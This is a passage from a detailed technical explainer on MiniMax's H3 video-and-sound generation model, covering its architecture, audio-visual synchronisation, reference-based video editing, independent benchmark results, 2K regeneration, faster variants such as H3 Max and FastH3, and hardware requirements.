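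The coordinates can visibly affect the output. In *h3-metal*, small pictures of 256 by 256 pixels had repeating lattice patterns. Halving the height and width coordinates removed the patterns without adding tokens.

#### Adjusting to the noise and the medium

About 13 billion of the 33 billion parameters have a narrower job. They belong to adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN, which adjusts the numbers in each token before they enter a layer:

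y = a(t, m) ⊙ norm(x) + b(t, m)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, and norm rescales it to a standard range. The lists a and b depend on the noise level t and the medium m (text, sound or picture). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Another list controls how much of the layer's result the network adds back to the token.

The adjustment matters because the network's task shifts from broad layout to fine detail as it removes the noise. Sound and picture tokens also need different treatment, even though they share the same attention weights. H3 has separate parameters for each medium only in AdaLN and the input and output layers. According to the model card, this separation improves quality with fairly little overhead.

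The AdaLN outputs don't depend on what the clip shows. If the series of noise levels is fixed, a program can compute the outputs once, store them, and leave the 13 billion parameters that produce them out of memory. Only the other 20 billion or so are needed for each clip, so H3-Base takes less memory to run than its total parameter count suggests.

#### Cutting down the comparisons

With text and sound included, the 15-second clip comes to roughly 110,000 tokens. Full attention compares every token with every other, making about 12 billion pairs for each of the 56 parallel comparisons in every block. Attention took more than 85 percent of the transformer's running time in the H3 runs that Xi and colleagues profiled.

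Many of those comparisons contribute almost nothing. For example, a patch of sky in the first second has little to do with the woman's shoe in the twelfth. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. In one method that LMSYS describes, the program divides the sequence into blocks of 64 tokens, quickly estimates which pairs of blocks matter most, and computes attention only for those.

MiniMax introduced its own form of sparse attention in the last stage of training, so the network could adapt to the missing comparisons. The company hasn't explained how H3 selects which comparisons to keep. The first open release supports only full attention, but MiniMax says in the model card that a later update will add the sparse version.

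#### Guidance without a second run

The downloadable weights produce the result of classifier-free guidance in a single run. Otherwise the calculation takes two:

v = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

where v₁ is the prediction with the description, v₀ is the one without it, and w sets how strongly the description counts. MiniMax doesn't disclose the value of w it used.

Many image and video programs accept a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, which replaces the empty description in the second run. H3-Base has no second run, so it can't use a negative prompt, and users have to rule out anything they don't want in the script itself.

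### How picture and sound come to match

At every pass, the transformer predicts the direction of the noise for picture and sound together. Every sound token can use information from every picture token, and vice versa.

In the car-door clip, the script includes the woman slamming the door but may not specify when. In the first passes, neither the picture nor the sound contains a definite slam. Perhaps the random noise happens to favour a door closing at around three seconds. The sound tokens for that moment can pick this up through attention, making a bang there slightly more likely in the next prediction. The bang in turn makes the door more likely to shut at three seconds rather than four. After enough passes, the slam occurs at the same moment in both picture and sound.

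H3 learned to match the timing of sound to picture because the two are usually synchronized in real clips. During training, a prediction that put a bang half a second after the impact had a larger error than one that put them together. Training penalized timing errors in the same way for lips and speech, footsteps, and music that changes at a cut.

A system that adds sound to a finished silent video can also match a bang to a slamming door, but it can't change the picture. If a woman's mouth moves for one second and her line takes two, the sound model has to speed up the speech or let it continue after her lips stop. H3 generates the picture and sound together, so it can keep her mouth moving until the line ends.

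*Soundwich* (2026), a research project, uses this to control individual sounds in H3's videos without retraining the model. In one example, the researchers replaced a detective's line, kept the new sound fixed, added a lot of noise to the picture, and had H3 regenerate the picture to fit. In another, they moved a cat's cry to a different time. The examples suggest that sound also influences the picture, though the project gives no figures for how closely the new picture follows the sound.

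The two media don't lose their noise at the same rate. Programs that run H3 use a separate setting, called a shift, for each: 12 for the picture and 3 for the sound. The usual formula turns an evenly spaced noise level t into

t′ = s · t / (1 + (s − 1) · t)

where s is the shift. A larger shift makes the system spend more of its passes at high noise. The formula gives these noise shares at different points in the process:

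| Share of passes completed | Noise in the picture | Noise in the sound |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 92% | 75% |
| 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 57% | 25% |

Halfway through generation, the picture is still almost all noise, while a quarter of the sound mixture is already signal. The rhythm of a spoken sentence or the timing of a bang could therefore settle early, and the picture could form around it. MiniMax doesn't explain the settings. A large shift is common for video because neighbouring pixels and frames are so similar that a clip remains recognisable under moderate noise. The model therefore has to determine most of the layout and movement while the noise is very strong.

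After the last pass, the two decoders work independently (vLLM, 2026). Neither can correct a mismatch, so lips and speech must already match in the latents.

### Speech, effects and music in one track

MiniMax trained H3-Base on speech, effects and music together, so the model has no separate speech generator, effects library or music model. The script's separate fields for soundscape and background music both influence the same sound latents.

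H3 therefore produces dialogue differently from ordinary text-to-speech followed by lip-syncing. The script contains the exact words, and the sound tokens attend to them. H3 has to work out from the text how long each word lasts, when the speaker breathes and how the room affects the voice. In one of the model card's cases, a man speaks 11 words in a 5-second clip. The script specifies the language, a calm delivery and that his lips should meet exactly when his voice stops, but it doesn't give a time for any word.

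At a normal speaking rate of two or three words a second, a 15-second clip has room for about 30 to 45 words of dialogue. A longer speech would be rushed or cut unless the user splits it across several clips.

Generating all the sounds together can make the mix more natural. In a street recording, the woman's voice, the traffic and the slam share the same acoustics. Background music often gets quieter when someone speaks. A model trained on complete soundtracks can reproduce both effects without a separate mixing step.

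H3 outputs one stereo track, without separate files for voice, effects and music, which makes the sound harder to edit. An editor who likes the performance but not the music can't simply mute the music. They would have to generate the clip again or use software that tries to separate the sounds.

*Soundwich* offers a way around this for people who run H3 themselves. It gives each sound source its own copy of the sound sequence, with a description of that source alone. All the copies receive the same picture information, and the picture can draw on all the sounds. For the car-door clip, the slam, the voice and the traffic could each have a separate track. In informal listening, without a controlled test, the researchers found that voices still suited the scene and the acoustics were broadly consistent. The picture tokens therefore seem to carry a good deal of information about how things should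 sound, such as the size of a room.

### Several shots in one clip

H3-Base generates all the shots of a clip together. MiniMax included clips with several shots from the start of training, so the training data had examples of how picture and sound behave at a cut. The picture usually changes completely, while a voice or traffic noise continues.

In the example, the close-up can draw on the wide shot for the woman's face, coat and hair. H3's attention also lets earlier tokens draw on later ones, so the detailed face in the close-up can influence the small one in the wide shot. For the same reason, a last frame that the user supplies can shape the clip from its first second.

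Scripts specify cuts to the thousandth of a second, but frames are about 42 milliseconds apart, so H3 can only cut at the nearest frame. A cut can also fall inside a group of four frames that share a latent frame. That latent frame then has to represent the end of one shot and the beginning of the next, and the decoder has to separate them cleanly.

This continuity ends with the clip, because a second request starts from new noise and a new sequence, without access to the first. To continue the scene, the user has to supply the earlier clip's last frame, or provide pictures or part of that clip as reference files.

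### Two sets of weights

The transformer comes in two downloadable versions that share the same encoder and autoencoders. FL2VA, short for first and last frame to video and audio, takes text and frames as input. Ref2VA takes reference files and can also edit existing videos. MiniMax's guide to running H3 locally says the two aren't interchangeable.

Both versions start from noise in the same way but learned to use the extra tokens differently. In FL2VA, a supplied picture goes at the beginning or end of the clip. According to SGLang's documentation, each picture adds about 2,000 tokens in a modified version of the model. That is roughly twice the 1,008 tokens of a latent frame, which makes sense if the language model and the autoencoder each contribute a set. In Ref2VA, a picture has no fixed place in time, and the network has to use the script to determine which parts to copy, for example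 the woman's face but not the wall behind her.

Reference pictures can also have a higher resolution than the clip. By default, Diffusers scales their shorter side to 2,048 pixels. After the autoencoder compresses it, a square picture of that size takes up 4,096 tokens (64 by 64), about as many as four latent frames of the new video. The extra detail can help preserve a pattern or a logo, but several pictures this size make the sequence much longer.

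The division is less strict than the rules of MiniMax's own service suggest. SGLang lets users of Ref2VA add a first or last frame if they also supply at least one reference, but *h3-metal* doesn't. A modified model called Singularity merges the abilities of both versions into one set of weights, though it may copy references less faithfully than the official model, according to SGLang's documentation.

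These experiments suggest that the transformer's design doesn't require two versions. MiniMax may have found that specialised final training gave better results, or that separate versions were easier to run.

### Independent tests of speech and lip-sync

Two research teams have compared H3's sound with that of their own models. In *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), evaluators compared clips that H3 and Kandinsky 6.0 Video Pro made from text alone or from a supplied picture. H3 won by statistically significant margins on overall sound quality and on following the prompt's sound instructions. Many comparisons of speech quality and of how well the sound matched the picture ended in ties, and only some prompts were suitable for judging these qualities. The Kandinsky team had little reason to favor H3 over its own model.

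*DreamX-Creator* (2026) compares H3 with a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model, using automatic measurements on a public set of test cases. H3 did better on lip-sync. H3 and another larger system also scored higher than the smaller model on the overall appeal of the sound and on how well the kind of sound suited the picture. The researchers call the comparison preliminary.

*SyncReward* (2026) compared existing automatic measures of synchronisation with professionals' ratings of clips from eight systems that generate picture and sound. The automatic scores often differed substantially from the professionals' ratings, so a lead in an automatic lip-sync test may be hard to notice when watching the clips. The human comparison with Kandinsky is better evidence of synchronisation, and it produced many ties and no clear advantage for H3.

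Neither comparison tests stereo placement. In a suitable test, listeners would judge whether a car's sound moves from left to right as the car crosses the screen in that direction, and whether a voice stays in the centre.

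## How H3 edits an existing video

H3 edits an existing video by generating a new clip from it. The user submits the original as a reference video with a prompt describing the change, as H3 has no separate editing tool. MiniMax's API gives the original the same role as a clip supplied only for its camera movement, so the prompt has to make clear whether H3 should edit the clip or only borrow something from it.

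Runware's *Editing video*, a guide from a company that sells access to H3, gives a simple example of editing a daylight shot of a park bench. The prompt calls for a night sky, a glowing lamppost and moonlight on the grass, with the bench, the tree and the slow drift of the camera unchanged.

As with any reference file, the source video's tokens join the sequence, and the new clip's tokens can use them at every pass. A token for the armrest can match the armrest in the source, but a token for the sky has to differ from the source and match the script.

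H3 regenerates the whole frame, the bench as well as the sky, whereas conventional editing software can alter a selected region and leave the rest exactly as it was. The new bench is at best a very close imitation, because the autoencoder would lose a little detail even if the transformer reproduced the bench's latent perfectly. H3 also regenerates the soundtrack, and it outputs 24 frames a second even if the source has 60.

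Redrawing everything also lets H3 adjust the rest of the scene to match an edit. The light from the new lamp can fall on the bench, and a hand can change its grip when a glass replaces a cup. With conventional software, an artist would have to make those adjustments separately.

Runware tells users that H3 keeps whatever they don't mention, but also that the most common failure comes from not saying what to keep. The second statement fits the mechanism better, because H3 has to recreate the whole frame and a short list of things to preserve gives it useful information.

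### The man in the pink suit

The model card has the most detailed public example of an edit. The source clip shows a young man in a bright pink suit holding a small black lamb, with white lambs grazing on the hill behind him. The user also supplies a recording of a man's voice. *MiniMax H3 Prompting Guide + 44 Video Examples* (2026), by fal, another company that hosts H3, includes what appears to be the original request. In 20 words, it asks for the character to speak two lines in the voice from the recording.

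H3-Context-IR turns this into a script of about 500 words. It defines the man, including his clothes and the lamb, as Subject 1, and the source clip as Video 1. The clip's soundtrack becomes Audio 1, so the voice recording, which the user called Audio 1, becomes Audio 2. The summary labels the job as video editing, audio reference and audio reuse.

The next part assigns a label to each input:

| Input | Label | Meaning in this edit |
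|---|---|---|
| Subject 1, the man | fully_preserved | Keep his identity, hair, clothes and lamb, but make his mouth move |
| Video 1, the source clip | fully_preserved | Keep the framing, evening light, hill and white lambs |
| Audio 1, its soundtrack | partially_copy | Reuse the music under the new speech |
| Audio 2, the voice recording | reference | Use the sound of the voice, but not its words |

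The man counts as fully preserved even though his mouth moves differently, because the script defines him by his appearance, not his actions. Kapwing's *How to Prompt MiniMax H3 (Hailuo 3.0)* lists other labels in MiniMax's format. A picture or video can be partially_preserved or an attribute_transfer, which takes one property, such as the cut and colour of a jacket, without its wearer. Sound can be fully_copy. Pictures, videos and sounds can all be a weak_reference.

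These labels are words in a text prompt, so they work only as well as H3 has learned to follow them. H3 can still change pixels in anything labeled "fully preserved".

The script then describes the shot, including its dialogue. It labels the man as speaker S1 and puts each line, with its language in brackets, between a pair of markers. The two lines are "Follow the wind, live free" and "Leave worries behind, enjoy the moment". MiniMax added such markers to Qwen3-VL-32B's vocabulary to clearly separate the words H3-Base should speak from those that describe the scene. Software that runs H3 with the ordinary Qwen vocabulary would lose that separation.

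In the script, the man turns towards the horizon and strokes the lamb after the second line, and the camera slowly pushes in. If the source camera was still, H3-Context-IR has added a camera move to a clip whose framing it marks as preserved. Users who run H3-Base themselves can check the script for such changes and edit it before generating the video.

### Training on pairs of real material

H3 learned to edit from the generalised reference and editing examples in its training data. According to MiniMax's launch post, these came in four kinds:

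- an image paired with another image
- an image paired with a video
- a sound recording paired with another recording
- a video with sound paired with another video with sound

The description paired with two recordings of one speaker could be that the voice is the same but the words are different. A user who requests new dialogue in an existing voice is also asking for the same voice with different words.

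MiniMax says it built this data entirely from real material, which makes it easier to collect in large amounts. Researchers often manufacture editing pairs instead. In *OmniXRef*, for instance, Cong, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with videos that contained effects such as smoke. An image model removed the smoke from the first frame, and a video model carried the removal through the rest of the clip. This gave them two clips that matched closely except for the smoke.

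Real footage rarely contains such pairs. Two shots from the same film scene may share an actor, a room and the lighting, but the camera or the actor's pose has usually changed. MiniMax doesn't explain how it found its pairs. If many were like this, H3 was trained more on carrying a person or place into a new shot than on reproducing a shot frame by frame with one change.

### How closely H3 preserves the source

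Cong and colleagues, at Brown University and Adobe, tested a difficult kind of edit. Each of their 125 cases had a source video to change and a second video that supplied one attribute, such as an effect, a style or a camera movement. An AI judge scored the results out of 5. To score preservation, it checked whether the edit kept the rest of the source and whether it added unrelated material from the second video.

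| Preservation score | H3 | H3 after extra training | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, objects and backgrounds | 1.97 | 4.08 | 4.03 | 4.25 |
| Style | 1.75 | 4.40 | 3.95 | 3.02 |
| Visual effects | 1.90 | 4.85 | 3.74 | 2.84 |

The original H3 preserved the source video poorly, although its picture quality was the highest of any system in the first two categories. It seems to have generated a new video when the task required only a small change to the existing one.

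The second column is for a version of H3 that the researchers trained further, starting from the Ref2VA weights, on about 10 million of their own editing examples. They didn't change the architecture. The large improvement shows that a model can regenerate a whole clip and still stay close to the source. It also fits the idea that H3's original training had too few closely matched pairs, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. The retrained version had an advantage because its training data covered the same kinds of edit as the researchers' test.

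The low scores may not apply to simpler edits, where H3 has only one video and can't confuse it with another. H3 was at or near the top of a public ranking of video editors in August 2026, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Reference to Video*. *RefAdapt-DiT* (2026), a paper about faster generation, tested a four-step version of H3 on 100 cases from another editing test. Successive frames of the edited clips scored 0.990 for similarity, where 1 means identical. H3's edits therefore seem stable from frame to frame, but this score doesn't measure how closely they match the source.

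H3 also does much better when it can take something from a video without having to preserve the rest. On *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which tests generation from reference files, H3 scored above 90 out of 100 in every category for using the right part of a reference and applying it to the right target. The researchers ran H3-Context-IR first, so a good script may have contributed to these scores.

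### Replacing people and objects

In one of Runware's examples, a woman at a café table lifts a cappuccino and sips it. Runware prompted H3 to replace the cup with a tall glass of iced matcha and a straw, while keeping the woman, her exact movement, the table and the background. Runware reports that the lift and the sip match in the original and edited clips.

Users can also attach pictures of the replacements. One of fal's prompts replaces a child at the back of a group with a golden retriever from one picture, and another child's khaki jacket with a denim jacket from a second picture. Another prompt adds a person to the left of a group, wearing the same uniform and moving in time with the others. Runware advises users who want to remove an object to describe what should fill the space, since the source video may never show what is behind the object.

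H3 can make several changes at once. fal's longest example changes a newspaper into a green book, a chair into a red sofa and a photograph into a notebook. It also removes a pair of sunglasses, repairs a burning car and adds a tree. To remove the sunglasses, H3 has to invent the person's eyes unless they are visible elsewhere in the clip. fal doesn't report how many attempts the example took. Runware considers single edits more reliable and recommends making delicate changes one at a time.

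Replacing a person is harder when the clip has cuts. In *Update documentation to Please add how to character swap for Ref2V/Image to Video*, a user reports repeated failures to put a woman from a picture into an existing video. They then tried using only pictures, one of the woman and two to guide later shots. H3 used the right woman in the first shot, but the later shots showed the people from the guide pictures. In the script, the user defined those pictures as guides to viewpoint and placement but didn't tell H3 to discard the people in them. That omission may have contributed to the failure, though the user had also tried many other wordings.

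Faces can also change when a request includes speech. *MiniMax H3 Ref2VA + audio recasts identity* used face recognition software to compare generated faces with a portrait, and reports that the likeness was lost when the portrait was supplied as a reference picture with a speech recording. When the same portrait was the first frame and there was no sound, the average similarity was 0.886, where 1 is a perfect match. Both the mode and the sound changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the problem. Small faces are also a risk, and Kapwing recommends medium shots or close-ups when a person's identity matters.

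### Changing backgrounds and lighting

Conventional green-screen software makes the green areas transparent and puts another picture behind the actor. It keeps the actor's original pixels, but the lighting on the actor may not match the new background.

H3 makes all the changes to a video in a single generation. One example from fal uses a video of a performer in front of a green screen and a second video of a fairy-tale setting. The prompt is for a similar setting that responds to the performer's movements, with matching light on the performer. H3 can change the colour of a sleeve or add a shadow on the floor, but it also has to redraw the performer's face. Another fal prompt is to keep a room and replace only the view through its window with a supplied picture.

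A short prompt may be enough to change only the lighting. fal's prompt is just an instruction to change the clip from daytime to night. Runware's park-bench prompt also includes a request for crickets, so that the sound fits the new time of day.

H3 can keep the lighting of a reference when the user wants it to change. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to H3, supplied a clip of a ramen cook in an alley at night and asked for a new shot of her in a bright market the next morning. H3 moved her to the market but kept much of the darker look. The prompt had also asked H3 to keep the first clip's colour treatment, which conflicted with the request for a bright scene.

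### Adding effects and changing style

In an example from fal, a couple move closer together while hand-drawn orange marks multiply around them, and pink brushstrokes appear when they kiss. A picture supplies the drawing style. H3 has to place the marks around moving people and time the brushstrokes to the kiss, which an animator would otherwise do frame by frame.

H3 can also restyle only part of a scene. Another prompt turns the trees and cars in a street into Minecraft-style blocks, while the buildings and pedestrians stay realistic. The blocky cars still have to move correctly and cast shadows on a real street.

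Atlas Cloud converted its entire alley scene into anime. The edit kept the framing, props and camera's approach, but the new style was weakest in the first frames and became stronger once the camera was moving. An editor could trim a weak opening if the shot is long enough.

### Transferring motion and finishing 3D previews

Motion transfer applies an action from one video to a different subject. In fal's most demanding example, the source video shows three men in suits who drop to the floor, roll and jump past one another, and end in a pyramid. H3 has to replace them with three realistic capybaras that follow the same paths. In addition to the video, H3 gets a prompt describing the order of the moves, because the men's bodies are only a rough guide to how a capybara should move.

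Motion was H3's lowest-scoring category in the test by Li and colleagues, at 65.32 out of 100, slightly behind the best model's 68.58. The score averages fidelity to the reference, instruction following, and video quality. H3 scored about 94 for instruction following, so its other two scores must have averaged only about 51. H3 usually gave the movement to the right character, but inexact movement, lower picture quality, or both reduced its score substantially. Even with extra training from Cong and colleagues, H3 scored only 2.14 out of 5 for reproducing a reference movement in an existing clip.

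A related use starts from a greybox, a rough 3D animation made of plain grey shapes. Film and game studios use these to plan the layout, action and camera before adding materials and lighting. The user supplies the greybox as a reference video and describes the finished scene, or attaches pictures of the characters. H3 has to keep the positions and timing while adding surfaces, light and fine detail.

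H3 scored 72.94 on tasks of this type, close to the top score of 73.35, from Seedance 2.5. The score also covers line drawings and rough storyboards, so it doesn't measure how well H3 handles 3D previews alone. A greybox suits H3's method because the user wants almost every pixel to change.

### Extending a clip

Runware lists video continuation among H3's uses. The user supplies a clip as a reference video and describes what happens next. H3 can use the movement, sound and setting of the whole clip, but it returns the continuation as a separate video that the user has to join to the original.

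The join between the source video and its continuation may be visible because a request with a reference video can't also fix the first frame. If a runner's left foot is in the air at the end of the source, H3 may start the continuation with the right foot in the air. A user can instead submit the source's last frame as the first frame of a new video. This gives a much closer match at the join, but a still picture doesn't contain the runner's speed or the sound of the street.

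In Li and colleagues' test, H3 scored 73.90 on narrative tasks, behind Gemini Omni's 75.11. In some tasks, the model had to generate a new shot to follow a supplied one. In others, it started from a storyboard or a complete story. Models earned credit for a coherent next shot, which is easier to produce than a seamless extension of the same shot.

### Changing speech and sound

fal has an example of new dialogue that also changes the acting. A woman ends a relationship in the source clip, and a recording supplies a replacement line in which she asks the other person not to leave. The prompt asks H3 to adjust her performance as well as her lips, because the expression that suited the old line would contradict the new one.

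H3 may not reproduce music and other recordings exactly. Atlas Cloud gave it eight seconds of jazz and asked for the music under a scene with one spoken line. The soundtrack's changes in loudness had a correlation of only 0.25 with those in the recording, compared with −0.05 for a clip made without the recording. The speech would have lowered the correlation somewhat, but Atlas Cloud concluded that H3 had made its own mix. Someone who needs an exact song would do better to add it afterwards.

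H3 regenerates the picture in every edit, so even an edit meant to change only the soundtrack can alter the picture. If nobody's lips need to change, the user can avoid this by combining the sound from H3's clip with the original video.

### Adding titles and graphics

H3 can change the lettering on objects in a scene. In one of fal's examples, the illuminated sign of a FamilyMart shop becomes "HUHUI", a canned drink becomes Coca-Cola, and the last line of dialogue changes to match. New letters on a sign have to follow its angle and lighting as the camera moves.

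Adding titles and animated graphics requires less knowledge of the scene, but the user usually wants an exact typeface, spelling and position. The user can specify the words and when they appear in the prompt, and supply the design with a reference picture. But most of fal's title animation examples create a new video from still pictures, so they don't show how well H3 adds a title to existing footage without changing the rest of it.

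Runware warns that H3's edits can drift from the source in small text, exact logos, and busy crowds that have to match frame by frame. In all three, a small error is easy to notice and H3 has few tokens for each detail. Ordinary editing software is safer for adding a plain caption because it leaves the footage underneath unchanged.

### Fitting an edit into a longer video

The source video counts towards the 15-second total for reference videos, so a 10-second source leaves 5 seconds for a video that demonstrates a movement or an effect. A 15-second source leaves none, so any other visual guidance has to come from pictures. If the source lasts only 2 or 3 seconds, H3 has to generate extra footage to reach its minimum output length of 4 seconds.

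A one-minute scene needs at least four separate edits, and the matcha glass could change shape between them. Attaching the same picture of the glass and repeating the description of what to keep in each edit should help.

The ban on combining frames with reference videos also makes it harder to put an edited section back into a film, because an editor can't make the new clip begin and end on the exact frames where the untouched footage stops and resumes. Atlas Cloud found that its service accepts a request containing both a first frame and reference files, ignores one of them without an error message, and charges the full price.

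When an edit is meant to change only one part of the frame, the editor can use other software to lay that part of H3's clip over the original video, keeping the original pixels everywhere else. This works only if H3 has preserved the framing and timing closely enough for the two clips to line up.

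## 2K output, faster versions and price

H3-Regenerate-2K turns a 768p clip from H3-Base into a 2K one. In widescreen, the frame grows from 1,344 by 768 pixels to 2,560 by 1,440.

### How H3-Regenerate-2K works

Video systems often reach high resolution with an upscaler, a separate network that enlarges a finished clip. Developers usually train it by shrinking sharp videos and having the network restore the originals. It learns what skin, leaves and fabric look like up close and fills in plausible texture, but it has only the small clip to work from.

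Suppose an advertiser supplies a sharp photograph of a juice bottle and asks for a clip of someone pouring from it. In the 768p clip, the slogan on the label might be only 60 pixels wide, or about two tokens, with its letters blurred together. Many different slogans would look the same at that size, so an upscaler can't reliably recover the words from the blur.

H3-Regenerate-2K avoids some of this guessing by feeding the 768p clip back into the H3 base model together with the original inputs, which the model card calls in-context regeneration. MiniMax gives few details, but the clip presumably works much like a reference video, supplying the composition, movement and cuts, while the photograph supplies the slogan. The model can then use both to generate the larger label.

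This helps only if the original inputs contain the missing detail. In a text-only request for a street at night, the script may not mention the posters on a distant wall. H3 then has to invent their wording, as an upscaler would.

Regenerating a clip in 2K could also slightly change details that the user liked in the 768p version, such as a face or gesture. H3's edits often strayed from the source in Cong and colleagues' test, and regeneration may do the same. MiniMax may have trained regeneration to stay closer to the original, but it has published no measurements of this.

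No independent test seems to compare regeneration with an ordinary upscaler. The model card links to 768p and 2K versions of three sample clips, so viewers can judge what regeneration changes, but it doesn't include upscaled versions. A useful test would run the same 768p clips through both methods and count how many words viewers can read in each result.

### How much work the extra pixels take

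Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 2K frame has 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens, compared with 1,008 at 768p. The increase in tokens, and in the pairs that full attention compares, is

3,600 / 1,008 ≈ 3.6

3.57² ≈ 13

A 15-second clip has about 108,000 picture tokens at 768p and 385,000 at 2K. The work may increase by more than this, because the 768p clip also takes up space in the sequence. If H3 keeps all of that clip's tokens, the total is about 493,000, and full attention compares about 21 times as many pairs of tokens as it did for the 768p clip alone.

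In its launch post, MiniMax credits the new autoencoder with making 2K practical. A 15-second 2K clip would need more than 1.5 million tokens with the older design, four times as many as with the new one.

MiniMax charges only about 1.6 times as much for 2K as for 768p, so it probably avoids most of the extra work. Sparse attention would remove many of the comparisons. Regeneration may also need fewer passes, since the small clip already has the layout and movement, but MiniMax doesn't disclose the number of passes.

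### What the download lacks

People who download H3 still get only the 768p generator. In September, 黄 and 樊 (2026) noted in *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* that the download lacked the official script writer, H3-Regenerate-2K and MiniMax's sparse attention.

H3's 2K upscaler seems to have remained unreleased through November. In AlperKTS's thread *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler*, someone on MiniMax's side replied that the company would release it once the technology was stable. On November 24, vLLM's guide still listed enlargement from 768p to 1440p as "coming soon". *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026), a research paper from the same month, ran the downloaded weights with a shorter side of 768 pixels. MiniMax's sparse attention also appears to be unreleased, although other developers have added their own.

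The software can produce larger frames. vLLM's guide mentions a completed text-to-video run at 2,048 by 1,088 pixels on AMD chips, but doesn't assess the picture quality. Generating a large frame directly is also a different task from regenerating a small clip.

A user in the same thread asks whether feeding the small clip back into the base model would be enough. The model card's description makes that sound possible. But MiniMax says it held the part back because the system is complex, and it hasn't said whether the released weights can do this.

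For now, developers who generate a 768p clip on their own machines can upload it to MiniMax's servers for regeneration.

### Four versions in the API

By late November, MiniMax offered four versions of H3 through its API:

| Version | Resolutions | Length | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 768p, 2K | 4–15 seconds | High-quality video |
| H3 Highspeed | 480p, 768p | 4–15 seconds | A balance of quality and speed |
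| H3 Lite | 480p, 768p | 4–15 seconds | Lightweight generation |
| H3 Max | 480p, 768p | 5–15 seconds | Fast generation |

All four versions accept text, first and last frames, and reference files. Lite users have to choose an aspect ratio when they use reference files, while the other versions can set one automatically. MiniMax's documentation doesn't explain how the company made Highspeed and Lite, or how much quality they lose.

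### How fal made H3 Max

The hosting company fal released H3 Max on August 27, 2026. It trained H3's open weights further on new data, mainly to make the model follow prompts more closely and produce better-looking videos. According to fal's *MiniMax H3 Max video generator*, much of the computing went into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates clips, receives scores and adjusts towards higher scores. For this training, fal used tasks whose results it could verify.

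During training, people compared clips from successive versions on overall quality, understanding of the prompt, and aesthetics. At the same time, fal developed its software for running the model on Nvidia's GB200 chips. fal says it kept a speed improvement only if H3 Max held its place in these internal comparisons. It doesn't disclose how many passes H3 Max makes or how many chips it uses for each clip.

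H3 Max generates a 5-second clip at 768p in under 3 seconds, fast enough for continuous live video. 黄 and 樊 report that a developer used it to build Infinite Slop, a live AI video site that drew 37,000 viewers on its first day.

fal also offers a faster configuration, H3 Max Turbo. On September 8, it measured these generation times, in seconds:

| Clip | H3 Max | H3 Max Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 480p | 0.75 | 0.44 |
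| 5 seconds, 768p | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| 15 seconds, 768p | 15.17 | 8.44 |
| 15 seconds, 1080p | 17.63 | 13.56 |

The times cover only denoising. Queueing, rewriting the prompt and packaging the video take extra time. Prompt rewriting usually adds about a second at the default level but can take 30 seconds at the highest, far longer than the generation itself.

fal says H3 Max has about 35 times the throughput of MiniMax's official H3 service. It also says it runs ordinary H3 about 15 times faster than MiniMax does. If those figures are comparable, most of the advantage comes from fal's software and hardware, and the new model contributes a factor of a little over two.

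H3 Max's main drawback is that it lacks 2K output. fal's version is limited to 1080p, and the one in MiniMax's API to 768p. fal directs customers to standard H3 for 2K and video editing. At launch, H3 Max couldn't use reference files, but Runware's *MiniMax H3 Max* now lists support for up to nine pictures, three videos and three sound clips. fal hasn't released the new weights, as its *MiniMax H3 vs. MiniMax H3 Max* notes, so nobody else can modify H3 Max or run it at home.

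### Speed on data-centre chips

Standard H3 spends most of its generation time in the transformer's 49 passes. On eight Nvidia B300 chips, vLLM made a 10-second clip at 768p in 56.9 seconds, 51.8 of them in the transformer. Diffusers took 82.2 seconds for the same job, so the choice of software affects speed even when the model is the same.

Reducing the number of passes helps much more. Developers can do this through distillation, which means training a copy of the model to make similar clips in a few passes instead of many. The research group FastVideo used distillation to make FastH3, which needs only four passes.

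With added sparse attention, FastH3 generates 15 seconds of 768p video with sound in 10.8 seconds on eight B300 chips, compared with about 113 seconds for standard H3 on the same number of chips. vLLM hasn't finished comparing their quality, so it doesn't claim that FastH3 matches the original. The four-pass version works only from text, but newer eight-pass versions accept reference pictures.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Sol-H3*, went further at Nvidia. They combined a four-pass model with sparse attention and less precise arithmetic, and had an automated system search for faster low-level code and check its results. All the times below are for widescreen 768p:

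| Hardware | Clip | Standard H3 | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300 | 15 seconds | 113 seconds | 10.8 seconds (FastH3) |
| Eight GB200 | 15 seconds | 99.5 seconds | 6.1 seconds (Sol-H3) |
| One GB200 | 15 seconds | 747 seconds | 45.0 seconds (Sol-H3) |
| One RTX 5090 | 5 seconds | 1,045 seconds | 39.8 seconds (Sol-H3, two stages) |
| One DGX Spark | 5 seconds | 1,741 seconds | 56.2 seconds (Sol-H3, two stages) |

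The comparison between FastH3 and Sol-H3 is approximate. vLLM's times include packaging the MP4 file, while Nvidia's GB200 times don't. The standard H3 run on B300 chips also had to process a first and last frame, whereas the FastH3 run used only text.

Generation time grows faster than clip length because of attention. On one GB200, standard H3 needs 130 seconds to generate a 5-second clip and 747 seconds, almost six times as long, to generate a 15-second one.

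Reference videos take a lot of computation for the same reason. On four B300 chips, a 15-second clip based on two reference videos took vLLM about 13 minutes. Without reference files, Li, Yu and colleagues needed just over 3 minutes on four GB200 chips. They found that H3 could process the reference files fully in the first pass, then reuse the stored keys and values in later passes. This made the transformer up to 1.92 times faster with two reference videos, with only small visible differences.

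Other speedups reduce quality more. Li, Yu and colleagues found that sparse attention made the dialogue much worse, even in the version with the best picture score, so they kept full attention for the text, sound and reference tokens. In vLLM's test, reusing results from earlier passes for the whole clip cut the transformer's time by 30 percent, but the picture's structural similarity to the normal output fell to 0.831, where 1 means identical.

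### Memory and home computers

H3 is far too large to fit on a consumer graphics card. vLLM gives these sizes for the released weights at their normal 16-bit precision:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| FL2VA transformer (text and frames) | 66.3 GB |
| Ref2VA transformer (reference files) | 66.3 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-32B encoder, first 50 layers | 51.5 GB |
| Visual autoencoder | About 10 GB |
| Sound autoencoder | About 0.6 GB |

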